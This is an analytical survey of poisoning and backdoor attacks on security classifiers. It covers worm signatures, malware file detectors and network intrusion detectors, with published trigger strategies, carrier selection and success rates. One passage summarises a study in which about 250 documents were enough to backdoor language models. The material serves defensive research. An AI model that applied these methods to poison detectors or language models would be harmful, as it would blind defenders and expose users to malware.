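One attack targeted Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In one version, the signature is the list of byte strings that occur in every captured sample. Suppose a worm needs the string W to break into a computer, and its author adds the useless strings A, B and C to every copy. The signature will require all four. The author then stops including A, and the new copies no longer match. Once the system has captured one of them, it shortens the signature to W, B and C, and the author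 drops B. The signature takes three rounds to shrink to W alone, and in each round the worm spreads freely for a while.

Newsome and colleagues simulated this with 400 spurious strings, or red herrings, and a million vulnerable computers. They favoured the defence by assuming, unrealistically, that each new signature reached everyone instantly. Before the system had a correct signature, the worm infected about 5,000 computers without red herrings and 330,000 with them.

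In another variant, the worm's author doesn't have to watch for new signatures, because each copy of the worm includes a random selection of the spurious strings. If each of 400 strings appears in 99.5% of copies, about 242 of them will appear in all of the first 100 samples by chance, and the signature will require them. Only about 30% of new copies contain all 242, so the signature misses about 70% of them.

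Polygraph also had a naive Bayes version, against which red herrings failed. It counted only strings that were more common in malicious samples than in benign ones, and it set its alarm threshold using benign traffic. Extra suspicious strings therefore raised a worm's score without raising the threshold. When the worm's author dropped them, the score only fell back to what it would have been without them.

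A learner with this rule would also have resisted the backdoor in the worked example, because it ignores any pattern that is more common in benign records. But Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat it another way, by giving the worm's copies some of the strings that occur together in an unusual but legitimate type of request. The learner's signature then either blocks those legitimate requests or misses the worm. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a later conference talk, presents lower bounds on how quickly any learner of this kind can find a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

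Red herrings are probably less dangerous to a general malware classifier than to a worm signature. In a naive Bayes model that also counts missing features, the effect of a spurious feature that no benign record has depends on how many malicious training records carry it. If 99% do, its absence contributes −4.6 to the score, enough to hide the malware sample from the earlier example. If only 1% do, its absence contributes −0.01. One author may well have written every sample behind a worm signature, but no single author writes most of the malware in a training set that covers many families.

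### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

Papers on malware detectors usually report the share of the training data that the attacker altered. A vendor can lower that share by collecting more clean data, but this helps only if the attack depends on the share of altered samples rather than their number.

In the naive Bayes example, the share of altered records matters only if clean records with the pattern become more numerous as the dataset grows. With ten times as much clean data, each class would have 100,000 records, and the rare pattern would occur in about 50 of them. The same 100 altered records would then contribute only −1.10, leaving the malware sample at 87%. The attacker would need 1,000 altered records to bring it back down to 49%.

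But suppose no clean record has the pattern. Naive Bayes models commonly add 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With this correction, the pattern's contribution depends only on the number of altered records, so 100 of them contribute about −4.6 whether each class has 10,000 clean records or a million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the second kind of behaviour in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a large study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this,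 but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Anthropic cautions in its own summary that the result concerns simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether it holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. There are further reasons why it may not carry over to malware detectors:

- The researchers could choose a phrase that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Someone altering a working program has far fewer features to choose from, and their plausible values usually occur in clean files too.
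- The gibberish directly followed the trigger in the poisoned documents, and nothing in the test prompts pointed strongly the other way. A malware sample still has all its other suspicious features, which the trigger must outweigh.
- A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and a language model learns from predicting each of them. A malware record has one label.
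- Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data. LightGBM does not learn in small steps through the data in this way, as it normally fits each tree to the training set as a whole.

The malware experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share of altered records, because they kept the size of each training set fixed, so both rose together. But Utomo and colleagues' results on two datasets suggest that neither is enough to predict success. They poisoned 1% of each dataset, which came to 1,200 records for the 2018 edition of EMBER and 2,080 for the 2024 edition. With rare values and randomly chosen benign files, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on the 2018 edition but only 16% on the 2024 edition, despite the larger number of altered records. The two editions also differ in their files and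 features, and either could explain the gap.

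## How well does the attack work on classifiers of malware files?

In published experiments, poisoned classifiers have missed from a few per cent to almost all of the malware that carried the trigger. Much of this variation depends on which features the attacker can edit and which harmless training files contain the trigger. The number of poisoned files often matters less.

*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) credits Severi and colleagues with the first clean-label backdoor in a malware classifier, and later studies compare their triggers with the ones from that work. Severi and colleagues used the first edition of EMBER, which describes 1.1 million Windows programs. Its labelled training set has 600,000 programs and its test set has 200,000, and half of each set is malicious. They attacked LightGBM with EMBER's standard settings (100 trees with 31 leaves each)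 and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network. Before poisoning, LightGBM flagged 1.1% of benign files and missed 1.7% of malicious ones, while EmberNN flagged 0.7% and missed 1.1%.

### When the attacker can set any feature

Severi and colleagues chose triggers in two ways. In the independent strategy, the attacker takes the features with the largest total of absolute SHAP values and then picks a value for each one separately. This can simply be the rarest value in the data. Alternatively, the attacker picks the value $v$ with the lowest score

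$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum |S_v|,$$

where $c_v$ is the number of training files with that value and the sum adds up the absolute SHAP values that it received in those files. In an invented case, a value found in 2 files with a SHAP total of 0.1 scores 0.6, and a value found in 5,000 files with a total of 90 scores just over 90. A value found in 40 files with a total of 0.2 scores 0.225 and wins. The rule looks for values that are not extremely rare and that give the model only weak evidence. In practice it still avoids the most common values, because the SHAP total grows with every file.

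The combined strategy is the more careful method from the previous section, which uses only values that occur together in real benign files. It starts with the feature that pushes the classifier most strongly towards a benign label.

The attacker in the first experiments could set any of the 2,351 features and knew the model and its training data. At 1% poisoning, which is 6,000 files, the two models missed the following shares of triggered malware, averaged over five runs:

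| Model | Features in trigger | Independent, weak evidence | Independent, rarest value | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 4 | 60% | 69% | 46% |
| LightGBM | 8 | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| LightGBM | 16 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| EmberNN | 16 | 63% | 66% | 89% |
| EmberNN | 32 | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| EmberNN | 128 | 98% | 98% | 99% |

With an 8-feature trigger, LightGBM recognised less than 3% of the triggered malware. A 16-feature trigger needed far fewer poisoned files, and LightGBM missed 96% to 99% of the triggered malware when only 0.25% of the training files were poisoned. LightGBM's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

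Poisoning more of the training data did not always make the attack more effective. With the 16-feature weak-evidence trigger, EmberNN missed 79% of triggered malware at 0.5% poisoning, 63% at 1% and 46% at 2%. The choice of which harmless files received the trigger may explain this.

Some of the success in the last column is probably not due to poisoning. Tian and colleagues rebuilt these triggers and tried them on their own unpoisoned neural network. That network already missed 81% of the malware carrying a 16-feature combined trigger, so the trigger was mostly evading detection without any poisoning, and it fails the condition $F(x_T) = 1$ in the formula for a backdoor. The independent triggers met this condition on EMBER, since the unpoisoned network still caught all the malware that carried them.

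### With features that a real program can carry

The attack is much weaker when the attacker can use only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues could set on arbitrary Windows programs. In the runs they later used to test filters, again at 1% poisoning, LightGBM missed 41% of malware when the trigger used the rarest values and 44% when it used weak-evidence values. With the combined trigger, LightGBM missed only 17% and EmberNN 15%. Results vary between runs, and in the earlier table the attacker who could only query LightGBM did somewhat better, getting 55% of malware past it.

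The researchers also checked whether altered files still worked. They wrote a program that applies a trigger to real Windows files, tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones, and ran the results in a sandbox. The program successfully added the LightGBM trigger to 75 of the harmless files, and all 75 still looked benign. Of the malicious files, 47 were successfully altered and still behaved maliciously, compared with 93 before any change. Most failures occurred because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required.

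If 47% of malware samples that the attacker didn't write can carry the trigger, and the model misses 44% to 55% of those, the backdoor would hide roughly 21% to 26% of the samples, assuming that the two rates are independent. An attacker who writes new malware can plan for the trigger, so more of the samples could carry it.

After Tian and colleagues altered 100 harmless programs, 88 still ran and looked benign. Of 100 altered malicious programs, 81 still looked malicious, compared with 89 before the change. They present this as an improvement on the lower rate Severi and colleagues reported, but the two rates are not quite comparable, because Tian and colleagues had already discarded files that could not take the trigger values, whereas Severi and colleagues counted such files as failures.

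### PDF documents and Android apps

Severi and colleagues tried the combined strategy on two other file types. The PDF dataset, Contagio, has 10,000 documents with 135 features each. The model under attack was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. At 1.5% poisoning, a trigger of 30 editable features made the model miss an average of 79% of the malware carrying the trigger. At lower rates the results varied widely between runs, probably because the dataset is small and the editing tool could alter only some of the files correctly.

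Drebin, the Android dataset, has 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. For each app, it records the presence or absence of more than 545,000 properties, such as a request for camera access. To avoid breaking any app, the attackers changed only the lists of permissions and hardware components in its manifest, and only by adding entries. They had no access to the victim model, a linear classifier, and planned the attack with a LightGBM surrogate that used 991 preselected features. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the victim model missed 57% of the malware containing the trigger.

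Working files were easier to produce for Android. Tian and colleagues altered 200 apps, and all of them still worked in an emulator.

### Which harmless files carry the trigger

The attacks by Severi and colleagues used randomly chosen benign files as carriers. For their malware-like carriers, Utomo and colleagues used a selection rule from the 2025 paper *Not All Benignware Are Alike*. They trained LightGBM on a fifth of the labelled data from the 2018 edition of EMBER and from the 64-bit Windows part of the 2024 edition. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and the trigger features fixed, 17 for the older edition and 19 for the newer one, and varied only the values and the carriers. These are the attack success rates for six of their eight ways of choosing values:

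| Trigger values | 2018, random carriers | 2018, malware-like carriers | 2024, random carriers | 2024, malware-like carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 78% | 98% | 16% | 99% |
| Weak evidence | 70% | 99% | 15% | 99% |
| Weak evidence, found together in real files | 29% | 79% | 11% | 99% |
| Near the top of the usual range | 46% | 94% | 10% | 93% |
| Combined strategy | 47% | 87% | 7% | 72% |
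| Copied from typical benign files | 6% | 43% | 3% | 67% |

Malware-like carriers made every trigger more effective. On the 2024 edition, the eight triggers reached at most 18% with random carriers and at least 67% with malware-like ones. Testing only random carriers would therefore have suggested that a classifier trained on recent files is fairly safe.

The previous section linked this difference to the way each new tree in LightGBM corrects earlier errors, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the trees built so far give a benign carrier a probability $p$ of being malicious. The correct answer is 0, so the error still to be corrected is $p$. If the next tree puts $n$ such carriers in a leaf of their own, the training loss falls roughly in proportion to

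$$\frac{(np)^2}{np(1-p)} = \frac{np}{1-p}.$$

This comes to about 10 for 1,000 ordinary benign files with $p = 0.01$, and 1,500 for 1,000 malware-like ones with $p = 0.6$. A test for the trigger is therefore much more likely to be chosen in the second case. A neural network with the usual loss function also adjusts its weights more for records with a larger error.

This may also partly explain why random carriers did so badly on the newer data. The models there were slightly more accurate, at about 98.6% compared with 97.7%, so training on a random benign file probably corrected them less. Utomo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

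Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about carriers with a different method. For each benign file, they used a model trained on other files to estimate how atypical the file is of the benign class. They then ranked the files by p-value, which is the share of benign files that are at least as atypical. As carriers, they used files with a p-value below 0.01, roughly the most atypical 1%.

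They compared these carriers with the benign files closest to a given malware sample when every feature counts equally. With 30 poisoned files and the 16-feature weak-evidence trigger, the share of triggered malware that their neural network missed rose from 52% with the closest files to 94% with these carriers. So the carriers have to look like malware in the features the model relies on most, because a file can be numerically close to malware due to hundreds of features that hardly affect the verdict.

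They also found that adding typical benign files as carriers could weaken the attack on both their Windows and Android networks. The network already classifies such files correctly without the trigger, so training on them does little to teach it the trigger, and adding many of them dilutes the effect of the more useful carriers. That would fit the odd result for EmberNN, where four times as many randomly chosen carriers made the attack less successful.

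### Do malware-like carriers keep their benign label?

Utomo and colleagues did not modify any real files, so their study leaves open whether such carriers would work in practice. One risk for the attacker is that antivirus engines might also flag a harmless program that resembles malware. The program would then enter the training set labeled as malicious, but a clean-label attack needs it to be labeled as benign.

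Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, tested this on real Windows programs. They altered ordinary benign files until an existing detector rated them as probably malicious, rather than searching for benign files that already resembled malware, and then added the trigger. They submitted 200 of the altered programs to VirusTotal. The detector under attack gave these files an average score of 0.85 out of 1, but on average only about 0.5 antivirus engines flagged each file. Only 1% of the files reached five detections, the number at which EMBER's 2024 edition counts a file as malicious. One model can therefore rate a file as malicious even when almost none of the engines that decide its label flag it.

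Xin and colleagues attacked MalConv and a later version, MalConvGCG, which are neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a table of features. They updated pretrained copies on 32,000 files, of which 320 were poisoned. Averaged over five training runs, MalConv missed 5% of triggered malware when the carriers were otherwise unaltered. With the malware-like carriers, it missed 73% or 65%, depending on how the files had been altered. Single runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The paper's summary gives a higher figure of over 90%.

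The same method barely worked on MalConvGCG, where the share rose from 10% to 14%. Used alone, a more elaborate trigger from earlier research hid 65% of malware from this model, and combining it with the malware-like carriers raised this to over 99%.

Xin and colleagues checked that 1,000 altered files of each kind still had a valid program structure, but they did not run them. They argue that the changes affect only parts of the file that do not influence its behaviour. This is plausible, but some programs in Tian and colleagues' sandbox test stopped working because they check their own integrity.

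### Sparse features and very small amounts of poison

Tian and colleagues also looked for better trigger values. Many features of Windows programs have a huge possible range, but almost every file falls into a small part of it. They measure this with the variation ratio,

$$VR = 1 - \frac{f_m}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of files and $f_m$ is the number in the fullest of five equal segments of the feature's range. If 9,900 of 10,000 files have between 0 and 4 sections of some kind and the rest are spread up to 24, the ratio is 0.01. The attacker picks features with a low ratio and takes an existing value from the emptiest segment.

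Against a neural network trained on EMBER, a 4-feature trigger hid more than 99% of triggered malware with 30 poisoned files, or 0.005% of the labelled training set. With a 16-feature trigger, a single poisoned file could be enough. The attack also worked without control of every feature. When the trigger used 16 features that an attacker can set on real programs, and the carriers came from outside the victim's training data, 30 poisoned files still hid over 99.9% of triggered malware.

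But when Tian and colleagues planned the same attack on a neural network and then used it on LightGBM, even thousands of poisoned files had a limited effect, and the sparse values worked no better than the older triggers. Severi and colleagues, by contrast, found that LightGBM was the easier target.

The two kinds of model handle extreme values differently, which probably explains the reversal. Before training the network, Tian and colleagues rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value 20 becomes about 40, while most files stay close to 0. The network multiplies this number by a weight, so a tiny change to the weight can alter the verdict on triggered files without changing the others. A tree only compares the value with a threshold, so 20 passes a test for "more than 4" just as 5 does.

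Android features are either present or absent, so they have no extreme values, and the trigger needed more features. With 10 poisoned apps in a training set of 220,000, a 4-feature trigger hid 47% of malware from the Android network and a 16-feature trigger hid 95%.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

All these backdoors protect any malware that carries the trigger, including a rival's. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, point out that a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware. They designed a trigger that works only together with traits that the author's own samples already share. The classifier should still detect other malware that carries the trigger.

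To find such a trigger, they repeatedly adjusted it against a local copy of the classifier and then retrained the copy on the result. Each adjustment had to make the author's triggered samples look benign while keeping the verdicts on other triggered malware and on triggered benign apps correct. They then added the trigger to randomly chosen benign apps. The data consisted of 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, about 90% of them benign, and the victim was a neural network with 10,000 input features. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps, and repeated the attack for ten malware families. Five of them show the range of results:

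| Protected family | Triggered malware missed, protected family | Triggered malware missed, all other families |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |

The trigger also worked on other malware when the protected family had few distinctive features. Yang and colleagues found that the features common in Tencentprotect and Cussul are also common elsewhere, which makes it hard to find a trigger that works for only one family. The trigger often could not outweigh the many suspicious features in Airpush samples.

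The attack can still work when a vendor already knows older samples of the family. In tests on three families, Yang and colleagues put two thirds of each family's samples into the training set, correctly labeled as malicious, and the success rate stayed at 88% or higher. Limiting the attacker's knowledge of the training data reduced success more. When the attacker knew only a tenth of the data, the success rate stayed at 95% for Mobisec but fell to 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect.

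They also built triggers for these three families from fragments of real code taken from benign apps. They found suitable fragments for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and most fragments changed other features as well. The attack still hid 93% of Mobisec, 79% of Leadbolt and 92% of Tencentprotect. A narrow backdoor is also harder to notice. One method for inspecting finished models detected the attack by Severi and colleagues quite reliably, but did little better than guessing on this one.

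### Would it work on a real product?

Every experiment here except the attack on raw-byte detectors assumes that the attacker knows which features the victim computes. Tian and colleagues argue that some features are so useful that any vendor is likely to include them, and that an attacker could plant several backdoors based on different guesses about the features. They did not test how well guessing works. A detector that reads raw bytes has no feature list to keep secret, but Xin and colleagues needed to query the detector and see its scores before the update.

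Most of the data are old. Apart from the 2024 edition of EMBER, the newest dataset is Tian and colleagues' set of Android apps from 2017 to 2020. Age could bias the results in either direction. On the 2024 data, the original attack with random carriers became much weaker, while the version with malware-like carriers worked as well as before. Yang and colleagues split their apps at random instead of by date, so that changes in malware over time wouldn't affect the results. But a real attacker would have to plant the trigger months before using it, and the vendor might retrain the model in between.

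Half of the files in EMBER are malware, while nearly all the files on a customer's computer are harmless. An unbalanced training set does not seem to stop the attack, since it worked on Android collections with 90% or more benign apps. The larger difference is in the false positive rate. Severi and colleagues' clean LightGBM flagged 1.1% of benign files, which would mean about 1,100 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 harmless files. A vendor would have to set a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which probably helps the attacker. For example, if a malware sample has log-odds of +7, the trigger has to lower its score by 7 when the alarm threshold is 50%, but by only 2.4 when the threshold is 99% (log-odds of 4.6).

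The strongest reason for doubt is that products do not rely on one classifier. Yang and colleagues describe these models as a first line of defence that works alongside hand-written rules and passes difficult cases on to slower analysis, including by human experts. Severi and colleagues ran triggered malware in a sandbox and confirmed that it still worked because the sandbox detected it as malicious. This is some direct evidence that a second layer helps, since the trigger changes how one model classifies a file but not what the program does when it runs. An attacker who gets past the first layer still gains something, because these classifiers often decide whether a file may run on the customer's computer, and a later layer may raise the alarm only after the program has started.

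## Does it work when the features are computed from network and system logs?

Researchers have planted backdoors in network traffic classifiers with about as little poisoned data as attacks on file classifiers needed, and sometimes less. But they used recorded datasets, and the most striking result may depend on records that no real traffic could produce. Hardly anyone has tried the attack on classifiers that use a computer's event logs.

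Logs should be harder to poison than files. An attacker who writes a program chooses every byte of it, and the program becomes one training record. But a record computed from a network log often summarises many connections, and the attacker may have caused only a few of them.

### What extra connections can change

The invented office computer made three connections within 30 seconds, and the largest reply was 5,200 bytes. An attacker can never make this window carry the trigger from the earlier example, "5 TCP connections, and 4,000 bytes in the largest reply", because the attacker can add traffic but not remove it. Two more connections would bring the count to 5, but the largest reply would still be 5,200 bytes.

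A trigger with 9,000 bytes in the largest reply would fit. The attacker could add one connection that sends 400 bytes and receives 9,000 in half a second, and another that sends 200 bytes and receives 600 in 0.3 seconds:

| Feature | Before | After | Direction in which added traffic can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP connections | 3 | 5 | Up |
| Bytes sent, total | 3,600 | 4,200 | Up |
| Bytes sent, smallest | 300 | 200 | Down |
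| Bytes sent, largest | 2,400 | 2,400 | Up |
| Bytes received, total | 7,000 | 16,600 | Up |
| Bytes received, smallest | 700 | 600 | Down |
| Bytes received, largest | 5,200 | 9,000 | Up |
| Connection time, total (s) | 8.2 | 9.0 | Up |

The attacker wanted to change two of the eight features but changed seven. More would have changed in the full feature set that Severi and colleagues used in their network study. That set also includes packet counts, and a 9,000-byte reply needs at least seven packets on an ordinary office network. It also includes the number of outside addresses and the number of ports the computer contacted in the window, counted over traffic on every port. A connection to a new server therefore also changes the vectors that describe the computer's other traffic.

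The attacker does not know exactly where the windows begin either. A burst of connections that lasts six seconds has a one-in-five chance of straddling the border between two 30-second windows, which would split the trigger. The sums also change if the user opens another page on the same port. A maximum is more dependable than a sum, since it stays at 9,000 unless the user receives something larger. In practice, a trigger in aggregated traffic is more often a lower bound on a feature than an exact value. That should suit decision trees, which compare features with thresholds.

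*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) presents a tool for poisoning the traffic of industrial and household devices. The tool alters the packets themselves, because editing the features would require access to the software that computes them.

### Working backwards from the features

Severi and colleagues deal with this by first choosing a target feature vector and then looking for real connections that produce a similar one.

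The attack begins with the features that most help the classifier recognize malicious traffic. SHAP values can identify them, but the attacker would have to query the victim's model many times. The attacker can instead train a decision tree on a small collection of similar traffic and see which features it uses to separate the classes. The attack uses the top eight features in either case.

Next, they set the target value for each of the eight to its 95th percentile among malicious windows, which only one malicious window in twenty exceeds. High values suit an attacker who can only add traffic. The attacker's own malware also produces such values occasionally, so it can produce them again when the backdoor is needed.

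Eight values chosen one at a time may not be possible together, so the attacker picks the malicious window closest to all eight targets and finds the unbroken run of log lines that produced its values. The connections in this run are the trigger, and keeping the run unbroken preserves their order and timing. Software under the attacker's control then makes the same connections, in the same order, in windows that will be labeled benign.

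This attack gives benign training windows traits that the model would otherwise treat as signs of the botnet. That is nearly the reverse of some of the file attacks, where the attacker picked values that the model already associated with harmless programs.

The full trigger is conspicuous because it consists of malware traffic and can be large. Severi and colleagues tried two ways to make it less so. One, the reduced trigger, drops every connection that does not help to reach the eight values, such as those on other ports, and keeps the shortest unbroken run of connections that still produces those values.

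The generated trigger consists of synthetic connections. The fields that carry the pattern keep their values, and a statistical model fills in the others with values that are common in benign traffic. The model has to preserve the dependencies between fields. If the pattern requires TCP on port 80, the model first draws a service that occurs on port 80 and then a connection state that occurs with that service. It draws the number of packets sent, then a plausible number received in return, then a size for each packet. Apart from the pattern, the result should resemble ordinary web traffic.

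### Results on botnet traffic

The main experiment used the Neris scenario of CTU-13, a public dataset with about 9 million connections recorded on a university network, some from computers infected with the Neris botnet. Two of the three recording periods served as training data. The third supplied the test set and, separately, the attacker's own 15% sample. The attacks targeted a gradient boosting model (a series of decision trees, like LightGBM) and a neural network. For each attack, Severi and colleagues inserted the trigger into 200 test windows and averaged the success rates over five runs.

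Poisoning 0.1% of the training windows let up to 70% of the triggered botnet traffic get past the gradient boosting model. At 1%, 95% got past when a decision tree had picked the features by information gain, a measure of how well a feature separates the classes. With all three kinds of trigger, more than 80% got past at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above.

The attack was less effective against the neural network. The full trigger reached about 70%, the reduced one about 40%, and the generated one above 70%. The generated triggers were also consistently the smallest, so the attacker did not have to choose between success and stealth. Larger triggers of the other two kinds tended to work better, which seems to partly explain why results varied between runs, with the attack often doing either very well or rather badly.

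Selecting features with SHAP worked no better on average than selecting them with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own sample. Triggers built from eight random features gave erratic results, so the choice of features mattered. An attacker who uses the decision tree doesn't need to query the model, so withholding scores and limiting queries, as some advise, would not hinder them.

These figures look better for the attacker than those for malware files under realistic restrictions, where 1% poisoning with randomly chosen carriers hid at best roughly half of the triggered malware from LightGBM. One likely reason is that malicious windows are so rare. Suppose a training set has a million windows, 5,000 of them malicious. A poisoning rate of 0.1% then means 1,000 poisoned windows, or one for every five malicious ones. In EMBER, where half the files are malware, the same rate gives one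 poisoned file for every 500 malicious files. The network data therefore has far fewer malicious records that could counteract each poisoned one. The malicious class is also a single botnet, and the attacker has a sample of its traffic from the same recording as the test set. A company that trains on many kinds of malicious traffic would be harder to attack.

How the detector computes its features mattered much more than the type of trigger. In another experiment, the neural network took its inputs from an auto-encoder, a second network that learns to compress records into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct them. The auto-encoder worked on blocks of 100 consecutive connections, and Severi and colleagues fixed the trigger at 50 connections after smaller triggers had given poor results.

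| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate with auto-encoder features |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 63% |

Severi and colleagues expected the attack to work less well because the auto-encoder learns to reconstruct its input without using labels, so the poisoned labels can influence only the classifier that comes after it. The auto-encoder may not be a reliable defence, though, because they adapted the attack to the new features only by lengthening the trigger. An attacker who planned for the auto-encoder might do better.

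The attack also worked on a second botnet dataset, CIC IDS 2018, with traffic from the Zeus and Ares malware. It worked on two tasks outside security as well, where the aim was to get video traffic classified as file transfers or as chat. The results followed similar trends. The chat dataset was so small that 0.1% of its training set would have been one record.

### From recorded traffic to a live network

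Severi and colleagues respected the limits of problem space, but they inserted connections into recorded datasets rather than sending the trigger across a working network to check whether Zeek would log it as planned. They note that a window border can separate connections that depend on each other, as in the file transfer protocol FTP. They also note that the generated triggers could include TCP connections that cannot occur, because the statistical model does not encode the protocol's rules. The attacker could check each generated connection against a formal model of TCP and discard the impossible ones, but Severi and colleagues left this to future work.

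The experiments do not address a larger uncertainty, which is whether the company would label the poisoned windows benign. These windows have to come from computers that the company considers clean, yet the full and reduced triggers consist of connections copied from a botnet. If the company labels traffic by computer and does not know that one computer runs the attacker's software, the label stays benign. If it compares every connection with lists of known malicious addresses or behaviour, it may label some of the poisoned windows 1 (malicious), and they would then strengthen the detector. The generated trigger probably has the best chance of passing this check.

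The evidence that the triggers blend in is also weaker than it looks. Severi and colleagues compared the values of each log field in the poisoned and clean training data. At 1% poisoning, these datasets differed less than clean training and test data normally do, and the generated trigger produced the smallest difference. But most connections are the same in both datasets, so even a fairly odd trigger could pass this comparison.

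### Ten flows in a million

Spelter and colleagues report effective backdoors at a poisoning rate a hundred times lower, 0.001%. Their detector works with flows, which are records of single two-way exchanges between two computers, so the attacker does not have to account for other connections in the same window. The dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, describes each flow with over 80 features. The attacked model was a neural network with five hidden layers, used to recognise four kinds of attack traffic: botnets, brute-force password guessing, and two kinds of flooding that aim to overload a server.

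A rate of 0.001% means 10 altered flows per million, so a training set of 10 million flows would contain 100 of them. For brute-force traffic, Spelter and colleagues give these success rates:

| Poisoning rate | Altered flows per million | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |

At the headline poisoning rate of 0.001%, the backdoor in this case hid only about a quarter of the attack traffic, and it became reliable at a few times that rate. Triggers in three timing features did better: the longest gap between packets in a flow and the total of the gaps in each direction. Averaged over the four kinds of attack, a trigger in any one of these came close to the maximum effect at the lowest poisoning rates. Triggers in packet rates needed considerably more poison to have the same effect.

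Spelter and colleagues also spread triggers over two features. When they combined flow duration with the total of the gaps in the forward direction, the success rate for brute-force traffic was 80% at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, barely above the 79% in the table. Combining two packet rates that had been poor triggers separately gave a clearer gain, with the success rate approaching 100% even at the lowest poisoning rate tested.

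#### Did the altered flows keep their labels?

Spelter and colleagues describe an attacker who has limited control over the training data and modifies part of it, but they do not say whether the attacker flips labels. This matters because flipping labels requires access to them. *PCAP-Backdoor* describes manipulated labels as the typical approach to backdoors. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* explicitly assumes an attacker who can flip labels, for example by uploading a poisoned dataset to a hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, imitating the original dataset's site, or bribing a data-labeling company.

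The tiny poisoning rate suggests that the attacker flipped labels, but it is not conclusive, because Tian and colleagues needed only 30 correctly labelled files to attack a neural network.

#### Why timing?

Spelter and colleagues do not explain the ranking, but one of their results suggests a reason. In the model where the backdoor feature, a packet rate, came only 21st for sensitivity, the four most sensitive features all measured the gaps between packets. The network's output apparently already depended heavily on timing, which fits the earlier argument that influential features make better triggers.

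Extreme values may also contribute if a few flows last far longer than the rest. Such values are probably why Tian and colleagues needed so few files. But they cannot fully explain the ranking, because packet rates can be extreme too. The ranking may also depend on the values that Spelter and colleagues wrote into each feature.

#### Could real traffic produce these flows?

Changing a single timing feature in the table often creates a flow that cannot exist. Suppose a flow has 20 packets and lasts 2 seconds, so its rate is 10 packets per second. If someone changes only the duration to 60 seconds, the record still lists 10 packets per second, when the correct rate is now one packet every 3 seconds. Similarly, the gaps between packets in one direction cannot add up to more than the flow's duration, because their total is the time from the first packet in that direction to the last.

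A program that opens a connection can easily produce a long flow by waiting. If it pauses for 58 seconds halfway through the invented flow, the duration becomes 60 seconds, but the rate also falls to 0.33 packets per second, the longest gap rises to at least 58 seconds, and the total gap time in each direction rises too. A trigger in real traffic would therefore change five or more features, whereas Spelter and colleagues altered one or two. Such a trigger might work even better, since two packet rates worked well together. But the researchers report no test with real traffic, so the figure of 10 flows per million applies to edits in a table and may not apply to an attacker who can only send packets.

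The real attack must also still work with the trigger in it. A botnet that reports to its operator once an hour can easily pause for a minute, but a flood of traffic meant to overload a server depends on speed, and long pauses in each flow could make it fail.

### Cruder poisoning of IoT detectors

An attacker may only want to make the detector worse. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to do this to detectors for the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of networked devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. They used three datasets, CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT, each with between 1 million and 2.2 million records. They tested four models, which were a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as naive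 Bayes does.

Wulnye and colleagues tested four poisoning attacks, one of which was label flipping. In feature impersonation, the attacker changes some features of malicious records so that they resemble benign traffic. Outlier injection adds extreme or noisy values to the data, and the last attack adds invented records that are statistically abnormal. None of the four plants a trigger, and the study measured the overall performance of the retrained models.

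Label flipping did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. The neural network and logistic regression lost the most accuracy, but the two tree-based models also lost a notable amount.

Feature impersonation had a sharp effect only on CICIoT2023, mainly on logistic regression and the neural network. It had little effect on the other two datasets. Outlier injection also hurt those two models on CICIoT2023, while the tree-based models kept their high scores on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. Adding invented records was the mildest attack and caused moderate losses for logistic regression on CICIoT2023.

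CICIoT2023 was a difficult dataset even without poison. The random forest was 99.3% accurate on it but had an F1 score of only 74%, and logistic regression scored 84% and 54%. On Edge-IIoTset, the neural network and the tree-based models all scored about 99%. Impersonation probably failed there because the classes are so easy to tell apart that changing a few features of some records leaves plenty of other evidence.

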